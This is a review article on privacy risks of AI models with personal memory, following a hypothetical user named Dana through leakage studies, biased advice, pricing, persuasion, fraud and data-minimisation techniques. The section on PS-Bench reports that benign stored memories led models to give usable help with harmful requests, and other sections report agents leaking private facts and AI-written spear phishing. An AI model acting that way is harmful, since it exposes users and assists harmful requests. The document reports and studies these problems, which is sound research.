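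Wang and Jiang then gave the agents privacy rules and vaguer phrases to use in place of sensitive facts. The agents stated far fewer private facts outright, but they began to hint at subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned. An agent that had said nothing about its user's diet might now mention "some health considerations". Overall leakage fell from 36% to 32% in two-party situations and rose from 11% to 13% in larger groups. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox.

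The paradox depends partly on the scoring. In Sarah's scenario, the list of acceptable phrases includes "health considerations that limit activity intensity", yet the scoring guide gives "medical reasons for needing lighter activity" as an example of a partial leak. Her friends would learn almost the same thing from either phrase. The practical advice is still sound, because if a task doesn't require mentioning Dana's health, leaving it out protects her better than mentioning it tactfully.

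*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) put 2,533 agents on a simulated forum for 25 simulated days. Each agent had an invented owner and about 97 facts about that person. The agents ran on three versions of GPT-5 and wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, of which roughly 2,500 revealed something private. A reply leaked private information 12.8% of the time if the one before it had, and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't.

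Priyanshu and colleagues describe this eightfold difference as social contagion, though elsewhere they put it at 5.1 times. Some of the difference probably comes from the subject of the thread. Over 16% of posts leaked in the forum's introductions section, compared with under 2% in some technical sections, so a leaking reply suggests the thread is one where agents talk about their owners. If a tenth of all replies were in sections where 10% leak, and the rest were in sections where 0.9% do, replies would leak more than three times as often after a leaking reply as after a clean one, even with no agent influencing another.

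In a more controlled experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time on a frozen copy of the forum, sometimes after planting popular posts in which other agents shared their owners' details. Telling the agents not to disclose private information reduced the number of posts that leaked it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

The paper's headline comparison, a reported rise in violations by OpenAI models from 19.95% on CIMemories to 45.3% on the forum, is weaker. The first number is exactly the average of the published CIMemories scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which measure the share of a person's facts that ever leak. The forum test checks each post for a leak, so the two percentages don't show that the forum setting doubles the risk. Priyanshu and colleagues also treat their violation counts as an upper bound.

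An agent that serves several people at once can reveal more information to the wrong person if it has a shared memory. *PiSAs* (2026) tested such systems and found that adding a shared memory raised task completeness from 58.9% to 65.5%, but also raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong person from 11.0% to 36.5%. With only private memories, that rate was 10.1%. A couple who share an assistant might accept this tradeoff for household bills but not for medical records.

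### What current products check

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. Only Gemini sent emails by itself during the tests. With the others, the user had to send the message and could check it first.

The researchers had filled the accounts with distinctive invented facts so that they could recognise any that leaked. Gemini's emails disclosed the fact being tested in 31.9% of attempts, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Across all attempts, 59 of the 83 facts reached the recipient at least once, including a miscarriage and a family's rejection of a gay son. The emails rarely included identifiers such as passport numbers. The prompts were adversarial or imitated text that a user might paste in by accident, so 31.9% is not the leakage rate of everyday email. The results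 do show that Gemini's safeguards at the time protected identity numbers much better than medical or family history.

ChatGPT runs an extra check before it passes connected health data to another service, which is the right kind of safeguard. But Dana typed her remark about fasting rather than sharing it through a connected health source, so she can't assume the check would cover it.

Developers have also begun to test for the problem before release. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, lists contextual privacy among the behaviours it evaluates but omits it from the summary scorecard. A later model in the same family, Muse Spark 1.3, had the highest leakage in *InferPriv*, so such a test offers little reassurance without a published score and a threshold for release.

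Users can try to prevent leaks by inspecting and deleting memories, but these controls were unreliable in the audit. When Jarin and colleagues asked the assistants about each fact separately, the answers revealed a larger share of the facts than the memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot showed no stored facts on a memory page in the basic test. After the researchers deleted all memories and chats and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still disclosed the tested fact in an average of 17.8% of tests, and Claude in 2.1%. A longer wait might have lowered these figures, but users have no reason to expect such a delay after deleting their data.

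At the point of sending, the most useful addition would be a draft that marks every detail taken from memory, so that Dana notices the sentence about diabetes and removes it before the loan officer reads it. Indirect clues are harder to catch this way. *Beyond PII* found that people are poor at recognising what a text reveals, so Dana might approve the refrigerator request without noticing what it implies. For messages like that, the assistant would have to add a plain warning, such as "this may suggest that you have a medical condition", and offer a version without the clue.

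## How detailed profiles are used against people

The sentence about diabetes in Dana's loan letter hurts her only if someone acts on it. That could be the loan officer, a shop that buys her data, a thief who steals it or a lawyer who gets it through a court. Her assistant can also hurt her without revealing anything, by giving her worse advice than it would give someone else with the same question.

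### Unequal treatment

A detailed profile can work against someone without anyone intending it. A model can learn from its training text that richer people tend to get more medical tests or take more financial risk, and the profile then indicates which kind of person is asking.

The largest medical test appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Researchers, most of them from New York's Mount Sinai hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds but identical clinical details, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further testing for patients labelled low-income (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

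*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study, gives more detail on the size of these effects. It used 500 cases written by Claude, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. The models answered multiple-choice questions about urgency, testing, treatment and mental health, once for an unlabelled patient and once for each of 23 labels. In one model, Qwen-2-72B, the high-income label raised the testing score by 0.22 on a four-step scale, equivalent to moving about 22 patients in 100 up one step, for instance from an X-ray to a CT scan.

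In this version, only four of the nine models varied significantly by label on testing, and only two on urgency. The problem seems more general in the larger study, since a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the study's patterns held in all nine models. The biggest differences were in mental health assessments, which models recommended six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others with the same symptoms.

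Different treatment isn't always worse. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover, and some of the extra scans for rich patients may have been unnecessary. But it is hard to see why income should determine whether someone medically needs a scan. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the differences didn't match what real doctors would recommend, and that prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. The study used models from 2024 and involved no real patients, so it can't show how many people have missed a test because of their profile.

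*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that clues to identity in a user's writing were enough to change models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. For example, the models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants. Deleting identity labels from a profile would therefore not fully prevent these differences.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts about their finances, then sent the prompts to GPT-5.2. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified equity funds by 0.54 percentage points compared with the male label. Differences between what men and women had written lowered it for women by a further 0.96 points. Race labels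 had essentially no effect.

The label's effect of half a percentage point is small compared with the model's own inconsistency. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation), about twelve times the effect of the label. But a consistent tilt can still matter over many years of advice, because random variation tends to cancel out. In a simulation of people who followed the advice throughout their working lives, prompts written by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60, a gap of 4.1%. Some of that gap comes from women asking about different things, such as debt and safe deposits, and the simulation doesn't show how much comes from GPT-5.2 treating them differently.

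The same advice would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend, with bigger savings buffers and fewer bets on single stocks. A woman who followed it could be better off than before but still end up behind a man who asked the same question. Choukhmane and colleagues note that they tested the effect of stating a gender, and that an assistant's memory might convey gender in subtler ways. It is still unknown how a long profile like Dana's would change the advice.

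The gaps were much larger in India. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was given only a person's gender, the monthly income it projected after advice was about 5,500 rupees (24.5%) higher for men than for women. Adding the person's district cut the gap to about 3,200 rupees. Adding their caste left it at about 5,100 rupees and also introduced differences between castes.

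The district result complicates the case for withholding data, because a model given less information about a person may rely more heavily on the one detail it has. Giving Dana's assistant her actual income leaves less need to infer it from her gender.

### Pricing and advertising

An assistant can cost people money by sending them to more expensive places. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), the venues that models recommended to the highest-income profiles cost $13.30 more per transaction than those they recommended to the lowest-income profiles. Some of this gap is useful personalisation, since a student probably doesn't want an expensive restaurant. But the models also recommended cheaper and less visited venues to women than to men, which budgets don't obviously explain.

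In surveillance pricing, retailers, airlines and ride-hailing companies, along with the firms that sell them pricing software, use personal data to decide what a particular person pays. They could use the person's location, shopping habits or income. A seller might charge someone more for glucose sensors if it knew that they couldn't do without them.

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published early findings from an inquiry into the practice. The agency had been collecting documents since July 2024 from intermediary firms, including Mastercard and Accenture. Its staff found that retailers can track behaviour as minor as mouse movements, or the products someone leaves in an online cart, and use it to tailor prices (FTC, 2025). According to the FTC, the intermediary firms had access to data provided by consumers, data from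 third parties and inferred data. A wrong guess about Dana could therefore also affect what she pays.

The report is better evidence of what the tools can do than of what shops do with them. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that retailers "frequently" set prices using personal information. But the law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, dismissed the report as rushed, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

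Later evidence shows that prices for the same item differ between people, but it seldom shows why. Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025) describes a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart in which about three quarters of the products had different prices for different shoppers. One basket from a Safeway near Seattle cost between $114.34 and $123.93, a difference of about 8%. Consumer Reports estimated that such differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, although a family would lose that much only if it repeatedly got the higher prices.

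Instacart told Fortune (2025) that it had assigned prices in its tests at random, without using income, shopping history or other personal data. It then ended the tests. If its account is right, the best-measured case of people paying different prices was not surveillance pricing.

There is somewhat better evidence that sellers set prices by location. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that people in San Francisco saw higher prices than people in Phoenix for the same New York hotel rooms. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over app prices that changed with a customer's distance from the store. New York's city council has cited a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Nobody has published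 comparable evidence that a seller raised a price because of a diagnosis or a debt.

Lawmakers have not waited for it. Three states passed laws in 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* compares.

| State | What the law restricts | Who can enforce it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Higher food prices based on personal data | Attorney general | October 1, 2026 |
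| Connecticut | Surveillance pricing, with exceptions; sellers must also disclose when personal data raises a price | Attorney general | February 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Surveillance pricing; also new uses of electronic shelf labels, for one year | Several routes, including lawsuits by individuals | August 1, 2027 |

Seattle banned pricing based on personal data in October 2026, and New York's city council approved a ban in November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig distinguishes these rules from those, such as California's, that restrict pricing tools based on competitors' data. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

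These laws deal with prices. If an assistant steered Dana towards an expensive glucose meter that costs everyone the same, a ban on surveillance pricing probably wouldn't apply.

Advertising gives companies a reason to steer people in this way. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, except in some places such as the European Union. When Meta announced the change, it said it would not target advertisements using conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics, but it did not include money among its examples.

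*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to keep advertisements separate from answers and away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and not to sell conversations to advertisers. Debt wasn't among its examples of sensitive subjects either. If a lender pays to appear beside conversations about credit cards and Dana clicks, the lender can guess that she has card debt without OpenAI sharing any of her chat.

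Whether an advertisement is kept separate from the AI's answer matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

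| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

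Placing sponsored books first in the chat did not significantly change how often participants chose them compared with search. Having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled that rate, and labelling them as sponsored barely reduced it. Participants weren't obviously unhappy with their books. They were about as likely as anyone else to keep them when offered a dollar instead, and the share who did fell by only about five percentage points after they learned what had happened. The stakes were low, however, and people might feel differently about a bad loan.

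### Persuasion

The bookshop experiment didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about each shopper, so it doesn't show whether a profile would have made the chatbot more effective. That question matters to political campaigns, sellers and anyone else with something to promote. Two well-known experiments on political and social questions seem to have opposite results on whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive.

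*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of moving a participant towards its side than a human opponent without them. Human opponents did no better when they had the details.

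That headline figure combines the effect of debating a machine with the effect of personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 had 21.9% higher odds than a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 ÷ 1.219) suggests that the personal data alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The evidence for this gain is fairly weak (P = 0.04), since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 25 even if the data had no effect.

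Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation, from adding the person's stated views to the prompt to training models on data that included demographics. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, so personalisation increased the effect by roughly 5%. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

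Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Each version of GPT-4 in the debates faced only about 150 people. A study that small can detect only a large effect, so the effects it does detect are often overestimates. The true gain in the debates could be well below 49%.

The experiments also differed in how much personal data could help. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered a good deal. Hackenburg's models could go on for up to ten turns, and the most persuasive of them made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. With that many claims, one will probably suit the listener even if the model has no profile. People also reveal their objections as they talk, and the model can respond to those. Participants in the debate experiment also had to defend an assigned position, which tended to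 harden their views in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their details. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

Other studies don't settle whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an advertiser who relies on inferred data takes a risk. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), in its summary of the field, describes large studies in which microtargeting adds little to a strong generic prompt.

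Hackenburg and colleagues have the better estimate for political opinions, but it may not apply to Dana. Neither their models nor GPT-4 in the debates received a diagnosis or an overdue bill to exploit, and changing someone's view of school uniforms is a different task from selling a loan to a person who needs insulin by Friday. It is reasonable to fear that a seller could reach her when she is least able to refuse, and the European Union bans some AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities. However, no large experiment has measured how well this kind of targeting works, and testing it on real people in financial trouble would be hard to justify.

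A persuader may not need much of a profile. The changes that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive would also work on people who have never shared a personal detail with an assistant. Those changes also made the models' claims less accurate.

### Fraud and coercion

Fraudsters look for details that make a false message believable, such as the name of someone's bank or clinic, while blackmailers want facts that a person would pay to keep secret.

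In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how much personal details help phishing emails succeed. They sent harmless test emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of those who received generic phishing emails clicked the link, compared with 54% of those whose emails an AI system had written after researching them online. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate.

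With only about 25 people in each group, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the generic emails differed in other ways too. The more worrying result is that the automated emails did as well as the experts', since automation removes most of the labour that used to limit this kind of fraud to valuable targets. The system used only public information, so a message that mentioned Dana's card balance and her clinic might be even more convincing, though the experiment didn't test that.

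Criminals have exploited illness and debt without AI. In Finland, a hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo. When the company didn't pay a ransom, the hacker emailed patients in 2020 and threatened to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. A Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in 2024. In the US, the FTC sued a data broker called LeapLab in 2014 for selling people's payday loan applications, which included their bank account numbers. One buyer used such data to take money without permission from the accounts of applicants, who were targeted because they were short of cash.

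Location data can also expose people. In 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially available data from the dating app Grindr. The data did not include names, but the site matched one phone's movements to the home and workplace of a senior US priest, who resigned. The site presented this as journalism, but a blackmailer could have used the same method.

The data in these cases came from a clinic, loan applications and a dating app. An assistant's profile can hold all three kinds of information in one account, so a thief who got into Dana's account wouldn't need to combine sources. There is no public evidence yet of a large fraud based on stolen assistant profiles, so this remains a prediction.

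### Breaches and legal demands

Chats with AI systems have already reached people the users never intended. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details for a small share of paying subscribers. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database containing chat histories from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was publicly accessible on the internet. That summer, thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health and family problems, appeared in Google's search results because users had ticked a box to make a shared link discoverable. Many of them had probably not understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within days.

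It is much harder to establish what happened to these people afterwards. An exposed chat may harm nobody, or someone may lose a job because of it and never find out why.

Courts can also make a company keep chats that a user believes are gone. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, including those of people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September. If Dana had deleted her six chats about debt in June, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

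In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld the decision in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers were looking for evidence of copied articles rather than health information, and a court order restricted who could see the material. These safeguards help, but the re-identification experiments showed that removing names doesn't reliably hide the writer, so users still depend on the lawyers and experts to follow the rules.

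Police can ask for a particular person's data. *Forbes* reported in October 2025 on what it called the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's identity based on prompts, in a child abuse investigation. Police could in principle use the same kind of power to obtain conversations about an illness or an unpaid tax bill, and users can't know in advance which chats will interest an investigator. Unless a court suspends them, short retention periods protect users, because a company can't hand over data it has deleted.

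### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for breaches and legal demands, because both have involved AI chats and companies or courts have confirmed them. It is next strongest for fraud and coercion, which have harmed identifiable people, but with data from sources other than AI chats.

Unequal treatment is third. Several experiments, including one on a fairly recent model, have found it in the advice models give, but they did not measure what happened to people who followed that advice. Personalised persuasion is fourth. The experiments on it are large and careful, and the best of them suggests that personal data adds little to persuasiveness, at least in politics.

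Pricing and advertising rank last. Companies openly use chats to target advertisements, but there is hardly any public evidence that they set prices based on a person's health or finances. Sellers hold most of the records that would show it, so this ranking is the most likely to change once the nine companies have answered the FTC.

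## How much personal data good answers need

If a company holds less data about Dana, it has less to leak, sell or hand over to a court, but its assistant is more likely to give her the fasting advice meant for healthy adults. How much she should share therefore depends on how much each fact improves the answers, which several research groups have tried to measure.

### The case for a fuller profile

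One of these tests is in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health and money. Half come from Reddit posts and half are invented. Each scenario pairs a question with up to ten facts about the person asking, such as age, finances, health and current emotion. Six models answered the questions with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which was given the facts in both cases, scored the answers from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (strongly safe).

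The facts raised the average score from 2.79 to 4.00. GPT-4o's scores closely tracked human raters' scores in a check of 350 cases. However, the scoring scheme guaranteed part of the increase. One of its three components was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly tailor an answer to circumstances it doesn't know. Another was empathy, and the ten facts included the user's emotion. The third, sensitivity to risk, is closest to what Dana needs when she asks about fasting.

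When the researchers supplied one fact at a time, the user's emotion, mental health and history of self-harm helped most. The scenarios and the scoring both favoured emotional facts, so this ranking may not hold for questions about tax. But it suggests that deleting the most sensitive facts first could remove some of the most protective ones. Which facts are most useful also depends on the task. In *CASTLE* (2026), a similar test for students, the most useful single attribute was "recent feedback", which raised the average safety score from 2.18 to 3.90.

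*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined health and financial advice. People with professional experience in those fields described clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without seeing these profiles, and another model, o3, rated how safe the answers were. When o3 had no profile either, it rated the typical answer 5 out of 7 ("safe"). When it rated the same answers for highly vulnerable clients, the score dropped to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable clients the score was 5 or 6, so they had little to gain from sharing more personal data.

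The researchers then added one, three or five facts to the questions, choosing either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. Neither choice closed the gap. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they limited models to three facts. Supplying emotion, mental health and self-harm history for every question helped only moderately, while the best three facts for each question did better. They found the best three by testing all 120 combinations and keeping the highest score, which is an upper limit that no real system would reach. Still, both studies suggest that choosing facts to suit the question works better than using a fixed list.

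Having the right fact doesn't ensure that a model uses it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that gives models the user's profile along with the request. It has 157 profiles, each based on a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,936 pairs of profiles and requests. In 1,507 of the pairs, the request is harmless from most people but dangerous from the user in the profile, such as when someone with anorexia asks how long a person can go without eating.

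The safety score is the share of these dangerous requests that a model refuses. Eighteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 18.6%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 63.8%. The average was 10.3% for requests that endangered physical health.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they were. The test counts only refusals, and a refusal would be a poor response to Dana's fasting question because she needs to hear why fasting is risky for her and whom to ask about it. The researchers also cut answers off after 100 tokens (about 75 words), so they would have missed a warning that came later. Some of the expected refusals are debatable, such as declining to order margarita ingredients for a person with depression.

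Changing how the models answered made them safer without any extra data. In and colleagues had 15 of the models first list what they should avoid telling this user, and then answer with that list available. The average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, and that model also fulfilled slightly more of the harmless requests. Before collecting more data, a company that wants safer answers should therefore check whether its assistant uses the facts it already has.

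The safety argument for using personal data has no obvious limit. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, point out that an ordinary painkiller can seriously harm someone who takes blood thinners or has weak kidneys. Their system looks for such risks by searching the chat history for signs of the user's health, background and emotional state. This is attribute inference, and although it is used here to protect the user, it produces the same sensitive profile as it would for any other purpose.

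### When context makes a model less careful

Personal facts can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench to measure this. The researchers loaded ten characters' chat histories about ordinary subjects, such as hobbies and work, into five memory systems. They then gave five models harmful requests from existing safety tests, with and without three retrieved memories. An automatic detector counted the answers that gave usable help with something harmful. The ranges below cover the five memory systems.

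| Model | All requests, no memory | All requests, with memory | Financial requests, no memory | Financial requests, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5% | 20–26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 6% | 14–19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8% | 14–20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 4% | 8–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 4% | 16–28% |

The overall rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. In one example, a model with a stored memory that the user liked hiking treated a malicious request as an innocent question about campfires. Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation" because a harmless memory makes the motive for the request look harmless.

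The researchers tested the explanation by adding conversations on a single theme, such as illness, loneliness or shortage of money. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request. If Dana's assistant has a record of her debts, it may be more likely to help her hide them on a loan application. This complicates data minimisation, because a filter that keeps only relevant data would keep her debts when she asks about a loan.

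Vaguer memories seemed to do less damage. Mem0, which stores more abstract summaries than the other systems, had the smallest increase with four of the five models. Reminding the model not to treat personal information as a justification also helped. With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder cut harmful answers by an average of 27% across three memory systems, and in two of them the rate fell below the level without memory. That suggests the reminder made the model more cautious in general as well as less swayed by memories. It hardly affected how well those two systems answered questions about the user, but the third did noticeably worse. Memory had affected GPT-4o-mini less than the other models, so the reminder still needs testing on those.

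Most of the apparent conflict between U-SafeBench and PS-Bench arises because they cover opposite kinds of request. A profile helps when it shows that a request harmless for most people is dangerous for this user, but it does harm when it makes a request that is dangerous from anyone seem justified. An assistant could therefore decide whether a request is acceptable before it sees the profile, and use the profile only to shape the answer. This rule would sometimes be too strict, since a routine question from Dana, such as how much insulin is dangerous, would look alarming from a stranger. The assistant could make an exception for safety information that her doctor would give her anyway.

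### Minimisation as a procedure

Data minimisation is a legal duty in some places, but it is also something a developer can carry out and check.

1. State the purpose narrowly. "Personalise the assistant" would justify keeping everything, while "warn users when a diet could be dangerous for them" would not justify keeping a card balance.
2. Remove each fact in turn and see whether the answer gets worse. If Q(S) is the quality of the answer with the set of facts S, fact i can go when Q(S) − Q(S without i) is below a threshold chosen beforehand.
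3. Make the remaining facts as vague as the answer allows.
4. Give each fact an expiry date that suits how quickly it changes.
5. Block its use for other purposes unless the user agrees.

In the second step, a developer should remove facts one at a time and test again after each removal. Dana's diagnosis and her insulin prescription carry much of the same information, so removing either one alone might not change the answer. A developer who concluded that neither was needed and deleted both would lose the warning about fasting. Models' answers also vary from run to run, as GPT-5.2's investment advice did, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence.

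Averages can also mislead. A fact may change only one answer in 500, but if that answer could put someone in hospital without it, the developer should keep the fact. Developers can do all this testing with invented personas, so they needn't expose anyone's records.

Here is how the procedure might treat Dana's profile.

| Fact | Can she fast for a day? | Should she invest $300 a month? |
|---|---|---|
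| Type 1 diabetes | Keep | Drop, but count insulin in her essential costs |
| Age 46 | Drop | Drop until the cards are paid off |
| Income of $48,000 | Drop | Drop |
| $14,000 of card debt at 22% | Drop | Reduce to "card debt at over 20%" |
| Home town | Reduce to "an hour from an emergency department" | Drop |
| $300 a month to spare | Drop | Keep |

The fasting question should include Dana's exact diagnosis, type 1 diabetes, and not only her insulin use. Stopping insulin altogether is especially dangerous in type 1 diabetes, and the answer should warn her against it.

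Answering the investment question takes much less personal data than it first appears to. At 22% interest, paying off the cards beats investing whether she owes $5,000 or $20,000. The assistant can ask for the exact balance if she wants a repayment schedule. The size of her cash reserve depends on what she has to spend each month, which she can give as a single total that includes insulin, without naming an illness. If the assistant knows that total and the $300 she has left over, it doesn't need her income.

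Neither reduced list contains the combination of town, age and diagnosis that could identify Dana in a record without a name. The company still knows whose account it is, so the reduced lists help only when a log leaks, a contractor reads a chat or the assistant writes to someone else.

The procedure also shows that both answers need facts missing from Dana's profile. An eating disorder would change the advice on fasting, and an employer match on retirement contributions might offer a better return than paying off the cards. A company that collected more of the same kinds of data might still not learn either fact.

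### What each technical method hides

Some facts remain after this process, and developers can limit who sees them in several ways. Differential privacy is of little use here because a personal answer has to depend on that person's data.

**Query rewriting** changes a question before it reaches the assistant. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this in a tool called Attribution Shield, which turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. This gives the assistant less basis for saving a memory that the user smokes it. They tested two versions on about 36 queries. GPT-4o judged that 94% to 100% of the rewritten queries revealed less about the user, and human reviewers found that 87% to 91% remained as useful.

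This approach hides the link between the user and the subject, but the company can still see the subject. If Dana asks whether "a person with type 1 diabetes" can fast, the company can probably guess whom she means. The rewriting models also had 20 to 32 billion parameters and ran on a research institute's servers, so few people could run them at home.

*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) uses a small model with three billion parameters, intended to run on the user's own device, to rewrite the user's question so that it includes only the personal details the task needs. For example, the model should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for help with a computer program. A remote model answers the rewritten question, and a second small model on the device combines that answer with the original question.

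In training, each rewrite received a reward:

R = −1 if it reveals any sensitive detail the task doesn't need

R = ρ^α × L otherwise

Here ρ is the share of needed details that the rewrite keeps. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, which makes the first few details count most. L is at most 1 and shrinks if the rewrite is too long, so the model can't score well by padding. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for leaks, 49.7% of rewritten everyday queries revealed something unnecessary, compared with 8.0% under the full reward. When they instead removed the reward for keeping needed details, the rewriter kept 29.9% of them in medical questions, down from 71.0%. CIMemories reports a similar trade-off, with stricter privacy prompts making letters less complete.

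In the same experiment, the small models also answered without outside help, which shows how much accuracy is lost by **processing on the user's device**. The table gives their accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o scored 79.5% when given the full questions.

| Model on the device | Device only | With rewriting and GPT-4o's help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.0% | 41.2% |
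| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Keeping everything on the device therefore meant a loss of at least 19 percentage points, and rewriting recovered about a third of that with the best local model. The loss was smaller for everyday requests, where Llama matched or beat GPT-4o's answer 87% of the time alone and 94% of the time with rewriting. These small models date from 2024, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Processing on the device hides Dana's question from the company, but not from someone who gets into her phone, and it doesn't protect her if the assistant then puts her diagnosis in a letter.

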